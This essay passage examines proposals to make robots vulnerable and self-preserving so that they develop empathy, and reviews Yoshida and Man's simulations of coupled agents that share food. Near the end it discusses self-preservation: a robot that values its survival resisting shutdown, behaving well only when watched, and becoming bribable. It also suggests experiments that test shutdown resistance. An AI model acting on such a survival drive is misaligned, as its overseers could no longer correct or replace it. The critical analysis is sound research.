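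## The proposal to build robots that can be harmed

Byrnes doubts that anyone yet knows how to build concern for other people into a powerful AI. Damasio, who tested Elliot, thinks engineers should start by making machines concerned about themselves. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. Living things have goals of their own because they have to stay alive. Man and Damasio want intelligent machines to have a similar goal of self-preservation.

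Their model is homeostasis, which means keeping the body's internal states within limits compatible with life. If you get too hot, you sweat, feel uncomfortable and look for shade. Damasio thinks feelings are the mental expression of how well the body is doing. A machine could have internal variables that stand for its "integrity" or "health", such as temperature, battery charge and surface damage, and could act to keep them in balance.

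To make a robot resilient, Man and Damasio begin by "paradoxically, introducing vulnerability", in a passage that Nerdist quotes. They suggest a soft skin containing droplets of liquid metal. A tear in the skin changes how well it conducts electricity, so the robot can detect the damage. They write that even robots without full inner experience might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling" and would be better behaved. Their proposal does not require a conscious machine, whereas Graziano's remedy does, at least in his sense of the word.

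The 2019 paper is mostly about making machines more capable and giving them a source of motivation. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to sociopathic machines in *Preventing antisocial robots*, a paper in Science Robotics. Man, Damasio and the psychologist Jonas Kaplan are among the co-authors. They argue that artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour if it only reads emotions and performs suitable responses, and that we need AI that is vulnerable and fully empathic. Their route to it has three steps, which a warehouse robot can illustrate:

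1. The robot is vulnerable. Its skin can tear and its battery can run down.
2. It becomes averse to harm. It learns that the corner of a metal shelf can tear its skin, and keeps away from it.
3. It becomes concerned about others. It recognises that the corner could also cut a warehouse worker, and treats her injury as something to avoid.

Kaplan's reason for wanting an internal motive of this kind is that a model's makers can't write a rule for every decision. He told Crable that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated will also be able to do harmful things nobody anticipated.

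The third step is the difficult one. A robot that has completed the first two knows what damages a body and wants to protect its own. It could use the same knowledge to hurt the worker, as a torturer does.

### Sharing food in a simulation

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested the third step with simulated agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and added experiments on reading emotions in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

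The simplest simulation copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. It has two agents, but only one, the possessor, can reach the food. At each step the possessor either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent's energy is either high or low, and food makes it high. Without food, high energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

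The possessor learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on a number called the drive, D, which is larger when its energy is low:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

Here β is a positive constant, so the agent earns reward by reducing its drive, D, much as a hungry animal gets relief from eating. D is about 0.05 when the agent's energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low.

In some versions, Yoshida and Man coupled the possessor to its partner by adding half of the partner's drive to its own:

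D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

They called this affective empathy. In the cognitive empathy version, the possessor could see its partner's energy, but this did not affect the possessor's own drive.

| Version | Could see the partner's energy | Partner's drive counted | What the possessor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
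| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low |

Without coupling, eating is always the best choice for the possessor. Even if its energy is already high, eating removes the 10% chance that it will drop. With coupling, we can work out the best choice by calculating the average drive one step later:

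| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Average drive after eating | Average drive after passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.22 | 0.37 | Eat |
| High | Low | 1.55 | 0.37 | Pass |
| Low | High | 0.22 | 3.02 | Eat |
| Low | Low | 1.55 | 3.02 | Eat |

A coupled possessor that looks one step ahead therefore feeds itself first, then helps a partner in need. When its own energy is high and its partner's is low, passing food is better at any weight above 0.1, so the weight of 0.5 is more than enough. This is because the possessor takes only a 10% risk to solve a problem its partner already has. Since helping carries so little risk in this simulation, the results are weak evidence about how the agent would behave if helping were riskier.

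### Reading the partner's face

In these experiments, the possessor could either see its partner's exact energy or had it added directly to its drive, which is unrealistic. In later experiments, it had to infer the partner's energy from an "expression", a set of five numbers that stands in for a face. The same fixed formula turned energy into an expression in both agents. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same mapping to its partner.

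In one of these experiments, food was at one end of a row of five squares and the partner was trapped at the other, so the possessor had to carry food across. Each agent used 0.003 units of energy per step, and the run ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1. A partner that started at 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps.

When possessors had only cognitive empathy, runs lasted 295 to 368 steps on average, about as long as if they had never fed their partners. With affective empathy, the average was 2,147 steps. With full empathy and a trained ability to read expressions, it was 2,625 or 2,812 steps, depending on whether the possessor saw the partner's expression or its own estimate of the partner's energy.

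Yoshida and Man also tested coupled possessors that had never learned to read expressions, so they responded to a more or less meaningless estimate. Their runs still lasted between 1,125 and 1,628 steps on average. In this experiment, coupled agents that misread their partners did better than uncoupled agents that read them properly. Yoshida and Man had not expected this, and did not see it in the simpler food-sharing task.

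The con man is like an uncoupled possessor trained to read expressions well. He knows exactly how worried his victim is, but he gives her worry no weight when he decides what to do.

Man and Yoshida define vulnerability as a circular process in which an agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. The possessors in the first two simulations hardly fit this definition, because one with low energy could eat as easily as before. The two agents in a third simulation fit it better. Both could move around an open field, but either might have an accident that left it unable to move. It would then die in about 300 steps unless the other agent brought it food.

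The agents learned to help only when Yoshida and Man coupled them. Being vulnerable together was not enough here, even though a purely selfish agent could have had a reason to keep the other alive, since it might need rescuing itself one day. Different training might have taught uncoupled agents to trade favours.

### Psychopaths can be harmed too

The reply that psychopaths are conscious but still callous also applies to this proposal, because psychopaths are vulnerable too. They bleed, get hungry, need sleep and protect themselves from at least some dangers, yet they do not care about other people. Having a body to look after is therefore not enough to produce concern for others.

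An essay on the website Edge similarly argues that sharks and dolphins can both feel, but only dolphins feel for others, which is why they sometimes protect human swimmers from sharks. The essay concludes that anyone who builds a machine that can feel must also give it the ability to care.

A vulnerable machine could be worse than an invulnerable one, because the self-interest premise would now be true of it. In the earlier example of a kickback, accepting gained the buyer 5 and cost other people 50, but the purchasing agent had no use for a bribe. Suppose the manufacturer now gives the agent a "health" variable that rises when it has spare computing capacity, and the wholesaler offers to pay for more capacity. If c is the weight the agent gives to other people, the offer is worth:

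5 − 50c

The agent now accepts unless c is above 0.1, the same threshold as for the psychopathic buyer. The manufacturer has made the agent bribable and has to compensate by giving it more concern for others.

A robot that values its own survival would also be harder to switch off. It would have a reason to resist shutdown even if its replacement were excellent, whereas the agent without a self had no reason to resist if a replacement would place its orders equally well. Man and Damasio recommend giving machines a goal of self-preservation. Omohundro, whose paper on AI drives they cite, warned that this goal would emerge by itself and that engineers would need to counteract it.

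One advantage of a vulnerable robot is that it would have something to lose by mistreating the people it depends on for electricity and repairs. But it might behave well only when someone was watching, and it might also look for electricity and repairs elsewhere.

### Pain tolerance

Man and Damasio could answer that psychopaths are not fully vulnerable. The 2016 study by Brislin and colleagues, which Stewart and Nerantzi cite, linked callousness with higher pain tolerance. If we understand other people's pain through our own, someone who feels less pain may be less able to understand it in others. Psychopaths would then be partial evidence for the proposal, because they lack some of the vulnerability it would give machines.

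But a correlation can't show that reduced pain causes callousness. People born unable to feel pain would be a better test, since on this view they should be more callous than psychopaths.

Yoshida and Man's equation suggests another difficulty. Suppose Ben feels everything half as strongly as most people, and uses the same blunted system to respond to Anna's pain:

D = 0.5 × [D(Ben) + w × D(Anna)]

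Here w is the weight he gives her pain compared with his own. Halving both pains does not change w, so if he would have given Anna the last of the ice before, he still would. He would care less about both of them relative to other things he wanted, such as money, so he might be careless with his own safety as well as hers. That fits Cleckley's self-destructive patients fairly well. But a man who looks after himself and exploits everyone else must have a low w, and a higher tolerance of pain does not explain why.

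### Treating harm to others as harm to oneself

Damasio answers the reply that psychopaths are conscious but callous by saying that vulnerability must extend to other people. He told Crable in 2026 that an empathic AI has to "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". The coupling in Yoshida and Man's simulations makes agents behave this way, whereas psychopaths do not.

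His patent does not seem to cover this part of the idea. The application, *Design of Machines with Feeling Analogues* (2021), makes 20 claims about a system with a soft housing, sensors, and neural networks that can monitor its condition and adjust its tasks. None of the claims mentions harm to anyone else. The US patent office granted the patent in October 2024 as Damasio and Man's *Machines with feeling analogues*.

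In one of the application's examples, a robot meets an obstacle on the way to its destination. If its housing is already torn, it changes course to avoid another impact. If its housing is intact, it may carry on, because a collision would do it little damage. This is sensible if the obstacle is a cardboard box, but a soft robot could hurt a toddler without damaging itself. The robot also needs to consider the harm to the toddler, which the example leaves out.

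Crable describes a simpler way to connect the machine's health with its conduct, in which undesired actions upset its internal balance and good actions restore it. But someone has to decide which actions are undesired and detect them when they happen. The manufacturer already does this when it penalises the purchasing agent for lies that the auditor catches. Calling the penalty a loss of health would not help the auditor catch more lies.

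Coupling the machine to other people's actual condition is more promising, but the designer has to get the direction of its response right. A commenter on the LessWrong post *empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* suggested that a brain could send an empathic signal through a region that distinguishes friends from enemies, which could turn the signal into either shared happiness or schadenfreude, pleasure at someone else's misfortune. In the food-sharing simulation, changing the weight from 0.5 to −0.5 would give the possessor a reason to keep its partner hungry. Such an agent would be strongly affected by other people's suffering, but in the way that Lulla and colleagues found most characteristic of the Dark Triad.

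The size of the weight matters too. At a weight of 0.5, the possessor counts its own hunger twice as heavily as its partner's. It would save itself rather than one partner, but would save three partners rather than itself. A company that used such robots in a hospital would probably want them to save even one patient rather than themselves.

### Coupling without a vulnerable self

If coupling produces the helpful behaviour, perhaps a machine could have the coupling without the vulnerability. In the equation, this means deleting the possessor's own drive:

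D = w × D(partner)

Because it would gain nothing from eating, the possessor would pass food at every step, for any positive weight. If it needed energy to carry the food, it would also eat, but only enough to keep helping. These are predictions from the equation. Nobody has run this version, and every possessor simulated so far had needs of its own.

On his blog, Zdziarski gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which could save time by jumping the queue or by waving its arms and screaming until the other customers left. If the robot could estimate that they also wanted coffee quickly, its designers could penalize it for getting in their way. The robot needs a reasonable guess about what the customers want, but it doesn't need to be able to want coffee. AE Studio's training to increase the overlap between self and other also worked on language models that had no body to protect,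 although the experiment tested honesty towards a burglar rather than help for someone in need.

A vulnerable self might still be useful for learning about others. Yoshida and Man's possessor learned to read its partner's expression by studying its own, which it could not have done without an energy level. This worked because energy determined both agents' expressions in the same way. A robot with a low battery does not look much like a hungry person, so it would have trouble learning about human hunger from its own states. Engineers could instead train it on examples of people who had said how they felt.

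Vulnerability might help more with harms that nobody thought to include in the examples. A robot whose joints seized up in the cold might guess that a person locked in a cold store was in trouble. But a language model trained on text about hypothermia could make the same guess, and the robot's experience might mislead it about things that harm only people or only robots. For example, it might not recognize that a room without oxygen is dangerous to a person.

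The coupling apparently does not need to involve feeling either. The networks in the food-sharing task had hidden layers of only 16 units, and few people would think they suffered when their partners went hungry. "Affective empathy" in these experiments means that one agent's reward was calculated partly from a number describing another agent.

### Comparing four kinds of agent

To find out whether vulnerability adds anything, researchers would have to vary it separately from coupling. That requires four kinds of agent, and Yoshida and Man have tested only two of them:

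| | Not coupled to others | Coupled to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Has needs of its own** | Tested: did not learn to help | Tested: learned to help |
| **Has no needs of its own** | Not tested | Not tested |

An agent with neither needs nor coupling would have no reason to do anything, so the researchers would have to give all four agents the same task, such as delivering boxes for points. Helping a partner would take time away from deliveries, and the researchers could vary how much time. The agents should also be equally good at understanding their partners. Otherwise, a vulnerable agent might help more only because it understood its partner better.

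The coupled agents would probably help in ordinary cases whether or not they had needs of their own. Tests would be more informative in cases where vulnerability might make a difference. The researchers could give the partner a kind of trouble that was absent from training, to see whether agents with needs of their own recognised it more often. They could let the agents earn extra points by covering up the partner's signs of distress. They could also make food scarce, so that an agent with needs would have to go hungry to feed its partner, while an agent without needs would lose only some deliveries.

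Finally, they could try to switch each agent off while an equally good replacement was ready to take over its work and look after its partner. If the coupled agents without needs helped just as much as the vulnerable ones and resisted shutdown less, engineers would have no reason to make robots vulnerable in order to make them kind. If the vulnerable agents were much better at recognising new kinds of harm, engineers would have to weigh that advantage of Man and Damasio's proposal against any extra resistance to shutdown.
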